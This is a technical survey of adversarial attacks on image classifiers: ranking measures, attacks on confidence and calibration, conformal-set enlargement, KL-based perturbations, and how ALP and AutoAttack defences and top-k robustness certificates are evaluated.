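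Because many labels share a level, Song and colleagues used a variant called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √(P₁P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of untied pairs in the first and second lists. This variant can't reach 1 when only one of the lists has ties. Suppose one of 20 labels should be present and the other 19 absent. Only 19 of the 190 pairs have a desired order, so even a perfect output scores 19/√(19 × 190), or 0.32.

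The published scores look worse than they are. When Song and colleagues tried to remove the label "person" from 100 photographs that also had at least one other label, Rank II scored 0.320. It removed the label every time and kept all the others correct. Rank I scored 0.319, but the classifier still labeled 98% of the images it altered "person".

Rank I had put the labels in almost the right order without lowering the probability of "person" enough. The paper gives a simplified case where two present labels have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to remove the one at 0.98. That label already ranks below the one to keep, so Rank I's loss is zero before the attack changes anything.

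Tau is also a poor measure of how much an attack changes the output on ImageNet, because it counts every pair of classes equally. If an attack moved the five lowest-ranked classes to the top and left the other 995 in order, tau between the clean and attacked rankings would still be 0.98, while NDCG would fall sharply.

### Orders that stay close to the clean one

The test for an ordered attack does not depend on the clean ranking, except that it excludes the correct class. For a photograph of a dog, an attacker could fill all 30 places with other canines.

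An attacker might prefer a plausible list. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu imagine a tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay the treatment of a very-high-risk patient could make the tool rank "moderate", "low" and "minimal" first, in that order, since a jumbled list might make a doctor suspicious. But the paper's experiments used random lists, so the results don't show whether plausible ones are harder to detect.

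Zhang and Wu did compare close and distant lists, for k = 5 on ResNet-50. They used the five wrong classes with the highest clean scores, the five with the lowest scores, and the five most and least similar to the correct class by name. These are the results for distillation, with L2 changes in brackets:

| Chosen classes | 9 × 30 steps | 9 × 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest clean scores | 99.9% (3.78) | 100% (0.65) |
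| Most similar names | 96.5% (4.20) | 100% (1.05) |
| Random | 80.7% (5.13) | 100% (1.35) |
| Least similar names | 77.1% (5.35) | 100% (1.39) |
| Lowest clean scores | 68.6% (5.86) | 100% (1.47) |

With 1,000 steps per trial, the attack has a 100% success rate whether the five classes it moves to the top were originally ranked near the top or at the very bottom. Putting the five highest-scoring wrong classes in order needed an L2 change of 0.65, slightly less than the 0.70 needed for two random classes. A larger k therefore doesn't necessarily mean a harder attack or a larger change in the output.

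At k = 5, Zhang and Wu's results mostly agree with those of Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu. The latter found that the lowest-ranked classes were no harder to reach than random ones, and they present this as contradicting Zhang and Wu's result. But in Zhang and Wu's results, the big difference is between the highest-scoring classes and random ones, while the lowest-scoring classes are only a little harder to reach than random ones. RisingAttacK shows the same small difference on ResNet-50, where it needed an L2 change of 1.38 for the five lowest-ranked classes and 1.15 for random ones.

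At larger k, the order of the lowest-ranked classes was sometimes much easier to set than that of random classes. On DenseNet-121, RisingAttacK set the order of the 30 lowest-ranked classes for 85.2% of images, compared with 40.7% for 30 random classes. Perhaps an image's lowest-ranked classes resemble each other more than random classes do, so the same change to the image raises many of them together.

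An attack that sets the order of several classes can change the output a little or a lot, depending on the order chosen. Suppose the attacker in the four-class example can choose the place of every class, including the correct one. One order only swaps the two poodles at the top, as in attack A. Another reverses the clean list and puts the poodles last, as in attack B.

| Chosen order | Tau with clean list | Smallest L2 change in logits | Total variation from clean |
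| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miniature poodle, toy poodle, cocker spaniel, snowmobile | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.64 |
| Snowmobile, cocker spaniel, miniature poodle, toy poodle | −1 | 4.09 | 0.48 to almost 1 |

Both attacks would count as successes at k = 4. To reach the edge of the first order, an attacker only has to move the two poodle logits about 0.27 each, until they are equal. The smallest change that reaches the edge of the reversed order moves all four logits to their average, which gives every class a probability of 0.25.

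The ranges in the last column overlap because the order of the classes doesn't fully determine their probabilities. An attack that swaps the two poodles with high confidence can therefore have a higher total variation than one that reverses the whole list by small margins.

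## Attacks on the probabilities that can leave the label unchanged

An attack can change the probabilities a lot without changing the order of the classes. It then fails by every measure based on labels, because its fooling rate and targeted success rate are zero and the classifier's accuracy stays the same. It can still do harm, because many systems use the classifier's confidence to decide whether to act on the label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a hospital, where an attack that lowers a classifier's confidence in its correct answers could overload staff with unnecessary checks.

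### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it's right. Of all the images it labels with a confidence of 0.8, for instance, it should get 80% right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) measures the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

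ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total number.

Suppose a classifier labels ten images. It gives eight of its predictions a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right. It gives the other two 0.6, and one of those is right. The ECE is 0.8 × |0.875 − 0.9| + 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.04.

An attacker now lowers the classifier's confidence in all eight correct predictions to 0.55 and raises its confidence in the two wrong ones to 0.95. No label changes, but the ECE rises to 0.8 × |1 − 0.55| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.95| = 0.55.

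ECE can also miss damage. If the attacker gave all ten predictions a confidence of 0.8, the ECE would fall to zero, because the average confidence would equal the accuracy. But the confidence would no longer help tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### Making a classifier trust its mistakes

Selective prediction depends on telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The system answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of images it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, if the system answers only the eight images it is most confident about, its selective risk is 12.5% before the first attack and 25% after it. If it answers only the top two after the attack, both answers are wrong.

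Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack with this aim. It works as follows:

1. Compute whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the probability of the label that the classifier currently predicts.
2. If that label is correct, shift every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the probability. If it's wrong, shift every pixel the other way.
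3. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to a limit of 15 tries.
4. If every try changes the label, return the original image.

Step 2 is FGSM with a different objective. The attacker must know the correct labels, though Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply them. Some attackers wouldn't need the labels. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every "approve".

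The experiments used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The black-box version of the attack computes the gradient on ten ResNet-50 networks and takes only labels from the target network. The table shows the average selective risk over all levels of coverage for EfficientNet-B0, whose accuracy was 77.67% in every row.

| Attack | ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Average selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
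| None | 0 | 6.9% |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 8.1% |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 29.2% |
| White-box | 0.005 | 55.3% |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 18.5% |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 30.1% |

If the confidences were random, the expected risk at any coverage would be the network's overall error rate, e = 22.3%. Three of the attacks therefore made the confidences less useful than random ones. The average risk is highest when every wrong prediction has a higher confidence than every right one, which gives e(1 + ln(1/e)), or 55.8%. The largest white-box attack came within half a percentage point of that. With a threshold that let the network answer 20% of the images, almost all its answers were wrong.

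Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary image file to store. An ε of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one intensity level, so rounding would erase it. Even at 0.005, the repeated halving brought the average change below one level. The white-box results therefore apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network. The black-box attack at 0.05 changed pixels by about seven levels on average, which a file can store.

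Selective risk can rise a lot even when each output changes little. At ε = 0.0005, the correct class's probability fell by a factor of about 1.6 (a geometric average), while the average risk quadrupled. Selective risk depends on how the images are ranked, and small shifts in opposite directions can reverse their order. Total variation and KL divergence compare each image's output only with its own clean output.

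SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides whether to answer, was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, a version built on ResNet-18 answered 64.8% of the images and got 0.12% of those wrong. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the softmax probability, it got 8.0% wrong at the same coverage. Those errors made up 5.2% of all the images, which equals the network's entire error rate, so it was answering practically every image it misclassified. Attacking the separate output directly did slightly less damage.

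### Lowering and raising confidence

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes four attacks, all of which reject any change that would alter the label. The underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the predicted label and the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack pushes the predicted label's probability towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack combines the two, lowering confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does. The fourth picks a random confidence level for each image and moves the prediction towards it.

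These are the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, using a version of the Square Attack:

| Attack | ECE | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The overconfidence attack did the least harm because the network was usually right and already confident. On a vision transformer whose average confidence of 0.882 was too low for its 93.5% accuracy, the attack even improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.064 to 0.043.

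In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack can raise the ECE to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. It would do this by giving every wrong prediction a confidence of 1 and every right one a confidence barely above 1/K. The limit for this network is 0.99, but the attack reached only 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of steps, but the loss probably contributes too. The loss is already zero when the top two classes tie at 0.5 each, so the attack can stop there instead of spreading the probability over 100 classes.

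The attack needed fewer queries to lower confidence than to raise it. For images that the ResNet-50 labeled with about 90% confidence, it took an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. Average confidence ended at 77.9% after the decrease and 99.0% after the increase. The softmax accounts for part of the difference in queries, because the increase is about two and a half times as large as the decrease when measured in log-odds. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) also found it harder to make a small image classifier more certain than less certain.

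Label-preserving attacks are also harder to detect. SpectralDefense, a detector built for ordinary adversarial examples, was 98% accurate on the standard Square Attack on CIFAR-100. It was 65.5% accurate on the underconfidence version and 50.5% accurate on the overconfidence version, which is about chance.

More recent papers attack confidence in other kinds of model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) targets graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* attacks several methods of estimating a model's confidence in its written answer, while keeping the entire answer identical. None of the methods tested stayed both informative and robust.

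### Proving a limit on the damage

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tried to prove limits on how bad calibration can get under attack. To show why such a proof would be useful, they attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The attack lowered the correct class's probability without changing any label, and it raised the model's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%.

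Their proofs apply to smoothed classifiers, which combine a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. For such a classifier, earlier methods can guarantee with high probability that any change within a given L2 distance leaves the label the same and keeps the confidence between two limits.

The worst case is then easy to find for the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it's wrong). It occurs when the confidence is at its lower limit for every correct prediction and at its upper limit for every wrong one.

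ECE is harder to maximize than the Brier score because predictions can move between bins. Suppose an attack can set the confidence of a correct prediction anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70 and that of a wrong prediction anywhere from 0.50 to 0.65, and each bin is 0.1 wide. The Brier score is worst at 0.60 and 0.65, but both predictions are then in the same bin, where their errors partly cancel, and the ECE is only 0.125. Lowering the wrong prediction's confidence to 0.59 moves it into the bin below and raises the ECE to 0.495.

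Emde and colleagues therefore search over the confidences and the bins together. The search is approximate and could miss the true maximum, so it estimates the worst-case ECE but doesn't guarantee it. For adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 10.9% at an L2 distance of 0.05 and 49.3% at 0.5. Each estimate covers only predictions whose label provably can't change at that distance, so at 0.5 the average gap between confidence and accuracy could be about 49 percentage points without any of those labels changing.

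### Enlarging a set of plausible classes

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of plausible classes. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the set contains every class whose logit reaches a threshold. The threshold is chosen using separate calibration images so that the set includes the correct class at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same source in the same condition.

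An attack can enlarge the set by bringing the logits closer together. If the threshold is 3, clean logits of 8, 2, 1 and 0 give a set with one class. Attacked logits of 4, 3.8, 3.5 and 3.2 give a set with all four. The top label hasn't changed and the correct class is still in the set, but the set no longer excludes any class.

Bao and colleagues' attack, OPSA, doesn't need to know the threshold. It maximizes

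M = Σ σ((z_k − z_y) / T)

where z_y is the correct class's logit, the sum covers every class k, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). A class far above the correct one adds almost 1, and a class far below it adds almost 0. As T approaches zero, M approaches the correct class's rank minus one half. OPSA is therefore close to an attack that maximizes OLNR, and it allows the label to change.

They tested it with a budget of 8/255 on several adversarially trained ResNet-34 networks. The table shows the average number of classes in the set for networks trained with the TRADES method.

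| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.51 | 8.81 |
| AutoAttack | 2.66 | 13.70 |
| FGSM | 3.59 | 28.27 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 3.96 | 32.05 |
| OPSA, 10 steps | 4.02 | 32.30 |

OPSA barely beat ordinary PGD. AutoAttack is a stronger search than PGD or FGSM, but it enlarged the sets much less than either. This is probably because AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't change the label, so the sets for those images stay small.

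The researchers attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. This lowered the threshold, which kept the correct class in about 90% of the sets but also made the sets larger. With clean calibration images, the same attacks on the test images could have pushed the correct class below the threshold and out of the set. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes both harms. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how strongly to attack the calibration images so that coverage stays within a chosen range.

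### Perturbations that maximize KL divergence

Some perturbations aim directly at the whole output distribution. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the change r that moves the output furthest from the clean one:

r = argmax KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)), with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced this kind of attack. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the attack also works on unlabeled images.

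KL is never negative and is zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and a plain gradient step can't find r. Miyato and colleagues first move a tiny distance (10⁻⁶) in a random direction, compute the gradient at that point, and then take a full-sized step in the gradient's direction. Repeating the calculation would bring the step closer to the direction in which KL grows fastest, but they found that once was enough.

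When the logits change only slightly, KL is about half the variance of those changes, with each class weighted by its clean probability. In the four-class poodle example, raising the miniature poodle's logit by 0.5 gives a KL of about 0.03, while raising the snowmobile's by 0.5 gives less than 0.001. With a small budget, an attack on the whole distribution may therefore mostly move probability between the two poodles.

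*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a training method that uses a similar perturbation in every step. Its loss has one term for errors on clean images and another for the largest difference PGD can find between the clean and attacked outputs. PGD starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, again because the gradient of this difference is zero at the clean image.

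The paper measures the difference with cross-entropy, while later descriptions such as *SORA* (2026) use KL divergence. The choice doesn't affect which perturbation is best for the attacker, because cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output, and that entropy stays constant while the attacker searches.

Both methods use the perturbation to train a network whose output changes little around each image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a guide to a software library, notes that virtual adversarial examples aren't meant to cause misclassification. Zhang and colleagues use KL in training but not to compare attacks. They judge the trained network by its robust accuracy, which was 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD.

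KL divergence would have drawbacks as a scale. *THAT* (2021) argues that with many classes, the many small probabilities dominate the KL term in TRADES. KL weights each class by its clean probability, so this matters mainly when the small probabilities add up to a large share of the total, as they can when a classifier with 1,000 classes is unsure.

### A swap compared with a loss of confidence

Every attack in the next table starts from the same clean output for the toy poodle. The swap is attack A from the earlier examples.

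| Output | Toy poodle | Miniature poodle | Cocker spaniel | Snowmobile | KL from clean | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Loss of confidence | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.36 |

Only the swap changes the label, and it has the smallest effect by both measures. In the loss of confidence, the classifier goes from being nearly certain that the picture shows a poodle to having almost no idea. The KL divergence is almost seven times that of the swap, but the classes stay in the same order, so OLNR, Kendall's tau and NDCG would all show no change.

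The gain in confidence has the highest KL of the three because the miniature poodle loses nearly all its probability. But the classifier has only become more confident in the correct answer. A large KL means that the output has changed a lot, but the change isn't necessarily harmful.

Changing the label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large change in the output. A label change does require a total variation of at least half the gap between the top two clean probabilities, which is only 0.13 for the toy poodle. If the top two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.005, the minimum would be about 0.49. But with 1,000 classes, an attack could flatten that same output to about 0.001 per class, with the original label still just ahead, and the total variation would be about 0.99.

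## What strong and weak attacks show about a defence

A weak attack can make a poor defence look good. Brama and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that looks for weapons in images. Its classes include several types of shotgun that share most of their features, so a weak attack usually makes the scanner mistake one type for another. If the scanner resists such attacks in a test, it may look safe, yet a strong attack might still make it classify a shotgun as an animal.

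### Three defenses on VGG-19

To compare defenses, they used the collection of attacked images from their experiment with five attacks on VGG-19, all of which had fooled the network. They tried three defenses:

- Adversarial training, for which they retrained the network for ten passes through the data with correctly labeled attacked images included.
- Bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel value to one of 16 or 32 levels instead of 256.
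- Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons in one layer, here 10% or 30%, while the network classifies the image.

On images from the untargeted attacks, adversarial training and bit-depth reduction each restored more than half of the correct labels, and dropout restored about 20%. On images from the targeted attacks, dropout restored less than 10%, while the other two defenses depended less on the type of attack. A test with only untargeted attacks would therefore have made dropout look at least twice as effective as a test with only targeted ones. It wouldn't have changed the choice of defense, though, since dropout came last in both. (Bit-depth reduction also has a cost, because it lowers accuracy on clean images more.)

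Dropout helps most when the top two classes are nearly tied. Suppose an attack leaves "miniature poodle" 0.1 logits ahead of the correct label, "toy poodle", and dropout adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to that gap. The correct label then returns 42% of the time. If the gap were 1, it would return only 2% of the time.

After a targeted attack, removing the wrong label may not restore the correct one. When Brama and colleagues altered an image of a toy poodle so that the classifier labelled it a snowmobile, the next four classes were a retriever, a hyena, the miniature poodle and a jeep, and the toy poodle was eleventh. A small change that moved the snowmobile out of first place would probably have put another wrong label there.

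A strong attack can be easier to undo than a weak one. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, printing and photographing the images undid the least-likely-class attack far more often than it undid FGSM.

### What an untargeted test already covers

The shotgun argument seems to conflict with the fact that robustness to untargeted attacks implies robustness to targeted ones. If a classifier gives the correct label to every image within the perturbation budget of a photograph, it labels none of them "animal". So if a scanner identifies the exact type of shotgun under every allowed change, no allowed change can make it label the shotgun an animal.

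The converse is false. In the simplified poodle classifier with four features, an L2 change of 0.35 is enough to make "miniature poodle" level with "toy poodle". Making "snowmobile" level with both takes a change of about 3.65. (The earlier figure of 3.46 was for a classifier without the miniature poodle class.)

| L2 budget | Can the label change at all? | Can it become "snowmobile"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
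| 0.3 | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

With a budget of 1, this classifier would appear perfectly robust in a test that only targets "snowmobile", although an attacker can easily change its label.

The shotgun argument can still be right, because no test covers every image within the budget. A fixed collection of weak examples contains only the images that certain attacks found on a certain network. A defence can undo all of them and still leave other errors within the same budget. For instance, rounding pixels to 16 levels puts the allowed values 17 intensity steps apart, so it removes most changes of one or two steps. An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for changes that survive it.

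This reasoning also holds only if both kinds of attack have the same budget. Carlini and Wagner found that targeted attacks usually need larger changes, so a targeted image often lies outside the budget used in an untargeted test. Brama and colleagues' targeted images were probably also changed more than their untargeted ones, which may partly explain why dropout did worse on the targeted images.

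Croce and Hein tested two attacks on JEM-10, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a random component, both with a budget of 8/255. The classifier kept 63.1% accuracy under FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, but only 11.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed. They explain that FAB's images lie on or very near a decision boundary, so a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo the attack.

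The images had been built on JEM-0, a version of the classifier in which randomness has little influence, and FAB did no better there (66.5% against 7.2%). Either very little randomness is enough to undo FAB's images, or FAB often failed to find an error in the first place. Either way, someone who tested only with FAB would have greatly overestimated the defense. Auto-PGD had no target class in this test, so an attack can expose the weakness of such a defense without aiming at a distant class.

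Attacks aimed at distant classes matter most for images whose label an attack is already known to change, and there are many such images even for well-defended ImageNet classifiers. The classifier isn't robust to untargeted attacks on these images, so untargeted robustness can't rule out a change to a distant class. If an attack can change the label from one type of shotgun to another, only a further search can show whether it can also change the label to an animal.

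### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet defence only with targeted attacks because, like Kurakin and colleagues, they wanted to avoid counting swaps between similar dog breeds as successful attacks.

Their defense, known as ALP, adds a penalty to adversarial training:

loss = J + (λ/m) Σ D(z(xᵢ), z(xᵢ′))

J is the usual training loss, z(xᵢ) and z(xᵢ′) are the logits for a clean image and its attacked version, D is an L2 measure of the difference between them, m is the number of pairs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training only requires both images to get the correct label. ALP also penalizes changes in the logits of all the other classes, so it trains the network directly against a form of output disturbance.

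They trained an Inception v3 network this way and attacked it with a budget of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps, targeting either a random class or the least likely one. In the worst case, top-1 accuracy was 27.9% and top-5 accuracy was 55.4%. Adversarial training without the pairing penalty gave 3.9% and 10.3%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that came with the official code, using up to 1,000 steps of PGD with the same maximum budget.

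| Test at 16/255 | Correct label kept | Attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted, at most 10 steps (Kannan and colleagues) | 27.9% | not reported |
| Targeted, up to 1,000 steps (Engstrom and colleagues) | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, up to 1,000 steps (Engstrom and colleagues) | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The two percentages for the longer targeted attack don't add up to 100% because about 0.8% of the images ended up in a wrong class other than the target.

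The released ALP model failed against both targeted and untargeted attacks, so the figures don't support treating ALP as a defense that stops only targeted ones. The difference between 27.9% and 0.6% is at least partly due to search strength. When Engstrom and colleagues ran the evaluation code released with the defense, accuracy dropped significantly as they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100. They also plotted the loss around some test images and found that ALP sometimes made it bumpier, which would slow down an attack that follows gradients.

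The two tests also used different networks. The released model was a residual network, and Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the results in their paper came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%, although a ten-step attack is poor evidence for such a claim. (The later paper's table also lists 1.5% as the earlier result for PGD-based adversarial training. In Kannan and colleagues' own table that figure belongs to an older form of adversarial training, and the PGD-based one has 3.9%.)

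Targeted attacks would have been a weak test of the defense even if it had passed. Making a classifier output a chosen wrong class is harder than causing any error, so a successful targeted attack is good evidence that the attack is strong, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that resisting targeted attacks is a weaker claim for a defense than resisting untargeted ones. Kannan and colleagues also used targeted attacks to make their training images, so the training didn't directly search for whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

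Carlini and Wagner's results are better evidence that the converse fails in real networks. Reaching the hardest target classes took about seven times the L2 change needed for the easiest, so an attack with a budget between the two would be able to move a typical image to the easiest class but not to the hardest.

### Why AutoAttack aims at particular classes

AutoAttack, the standard test for defended classifiers, is meant to find any error, but two of its four attacks are targeted. They target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores for the clean image, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. On ImageNet, they are nine of 999 and usually include close relatives of the correct class, so these attacks aren't designed to produce a large output disturbance even though they are targeted.

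Part of the reason is that the untargeted version of FAB needs the gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and one other.

Targeted attacks also find more errors. Croce and Hein compared the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD, both with their logit-ratio loss, on 36 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of them. On an ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted version and 27.7% under the targeted one. The largest drop was on a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 48.4% to 35.9%.

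The comparison slightly favors the targeted version, which had nine runs per image against five for the untargeted one. Extra runs alone probably don't explain the larger drops, and on MNIST the untargeted version usually did better. A plausible explanation for the larger drops is that an untargeted attack keeps moving toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, even if that class can't overtake the correct one within the budget. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn makes the search try other directions.

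The loss for the targeted version is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z_y is the correct class's logit, z_t is the target's, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The top of the fraction compares the target only with the correct class. Once the target is ahead, the correct class can't be first, so the image is an error even if a third class beats both.

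### Keeping the correct label in the top k

Some researchers have redefined robustness to allow certain errors. Most of this work uses certificates, which are proofs that no change to a given image within a budget can have a particular effect on the classifier's output. A failed attack shows only that the attack didn't find such a change.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify that a label stays among the first k. They use a smoothed classifier, which here ranks the labels by how often the network predicts them for noisy copies of the image. For k = 1, the certified L2 distance is

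R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of copies that get the first and second labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For larger k, the distance comes from an equation that a computer solves by repeated halving.

Suppose the network calls 55% of the noisy copies "toy poodle", 40% "miniature poodle" and 3% "cocker spaniel", with σ = 0.5. The certificate for first place reaches a distance of only about 0.09. The certificate that toy poodle stays in the top two reaches about 0.50, because an attacker would also have to raise the spaniel above it. (In practice the shares are estimates, so the certified distances are a little shorter.)

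On ImageNet, the correct label was certified to stay in first place within a distance of 0.5 for 46.6% of test images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%. The network was the same each time, so the 16-point gain comes entirely from requiring the label to stay in the top five rather than in first place.

The certificate keeps the original label in the top five, but any other class could replace it in first place. If the original label is "toy poodle", an attack could still rank "snowmobile" first and "toy poodle" second. The certificate therefore suits a service that shows a person several suggested labels, but not a scanner that acts on the first one.

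Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, also object that Jia and colleagues check whether the correct label has a certificate, although nobody knows the correct label of a new image. Using the predicted label instead would defeat the purpose, since the reason for looking at the top k labels is that any of them might be right.

### Keeping the same set of classes

Leino and Fredrikson therefore certify the whole set of leading classes. An image is top-k robust if no change within the budget alters which k classes come first, though their order may change. This isn't always easier than ordinary robustness, because an image can be top-1 robust but not top-2 robust if the classifier is certain of its first choice and its second and third are nearly tied. Leino and Fredrikson call an image relaxed top-K robust if it is top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K.

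In the four-class example, the toy poodle's logit is 0.54 above the miniature poodle's, which is 3.18 above the spaniel's. Suppose a proof shows that no allowed change to the image can alter the gap between any two logits by more than 1. The two poodles could swap ranks, so the image isn't robust in the ordinary sense. But neither poodle can fall below the spaniel, so the image is top-2 robust, and "snowmobile" can't become the label.

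A top-k certificate also limits the two rank measures of output disturbance. If the same k classes stay at the top, the old label can't fall below rank k, and the new label must have been among the top k for the clean image. The probabilities of those k classes can still change a lot.

The second definition, affinity robustness, requires the certified set to fit inside a pre-approved group of classes, such as one of CIFAR-100's 20 coarse classes. Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for each definition and let them reject any image they could not certify. The table shows results for an L2 budget of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite photographs with ten land-use labels, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

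| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified set includes correct label | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroSAT | Ordinary | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity (highways, rivers and crops) | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affinity (coarse classes) | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 22.4% | 63.9% |
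| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from counting more outputs as correct. The looser goal may also help training a little. On CIFAR-100, 5% of the images that the ordinary network rejected got a top-1 certificate from the relaxed one. The Tiny-ImageNet figures are less encouraging. A certificate proves only that the output is stable, and only about half of the relaxed network's certified sets contain the correct label.

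EuroSAT shows why a strict boundary between classes can be unreasonable. Each picture has one label, but a photograph labeled "highway" may also show a field or a river. The ordinary network rejected 39% of the highway pictures, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those rejected pictures. For some pictures of a road through farmland, the certified set included both "highway" and "annual crop".

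Relaxed top-K robustness doesn't restrict which classes may appear together in a certified set. On CIFAR-100, 78% of the relaxed network's certified sets fell within one coarse class, even though nothing in its training required this. The other 22% spanned more than one coarse class, so an attacker might have been able to move those images to another coarse class without violating the guarantee.

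### Measuring the change by its direction

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) changes which perturbations an attacker may use. Its threat model, Projected Displacement, measures how far a change δ moves an image x towards training images of other classes:

threat = max ⟨δ, u⟩ / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖)

Here x̃ is a training image from another class, u is the direction from x to x̃, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in that direction, with movement away from x̃ counting as zero. The maximum covers 50 images from each of the other classes. Moving x a quarter of the way to any of them gives a threat of at least 0.5. Heavy blur can change many pixels without bringing the image closer to another class, so it can have a low threat despite a large norm.

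A weighted version multiplies the bottom of the fraction by W, a distance between the two classes that runs from 0 to 1. W takes the smallest of three distances (in pixels, in appearance and in WordNet) and squares it. If W is 0.25 for two breeds of hound, a change towards the other breed counts as four times as large, so the attacker has less room to make it. (Taken literally, the formula gives each class's nearest neighbor a weight of zero and then divides by it, so the software presumably treats that case differently.)

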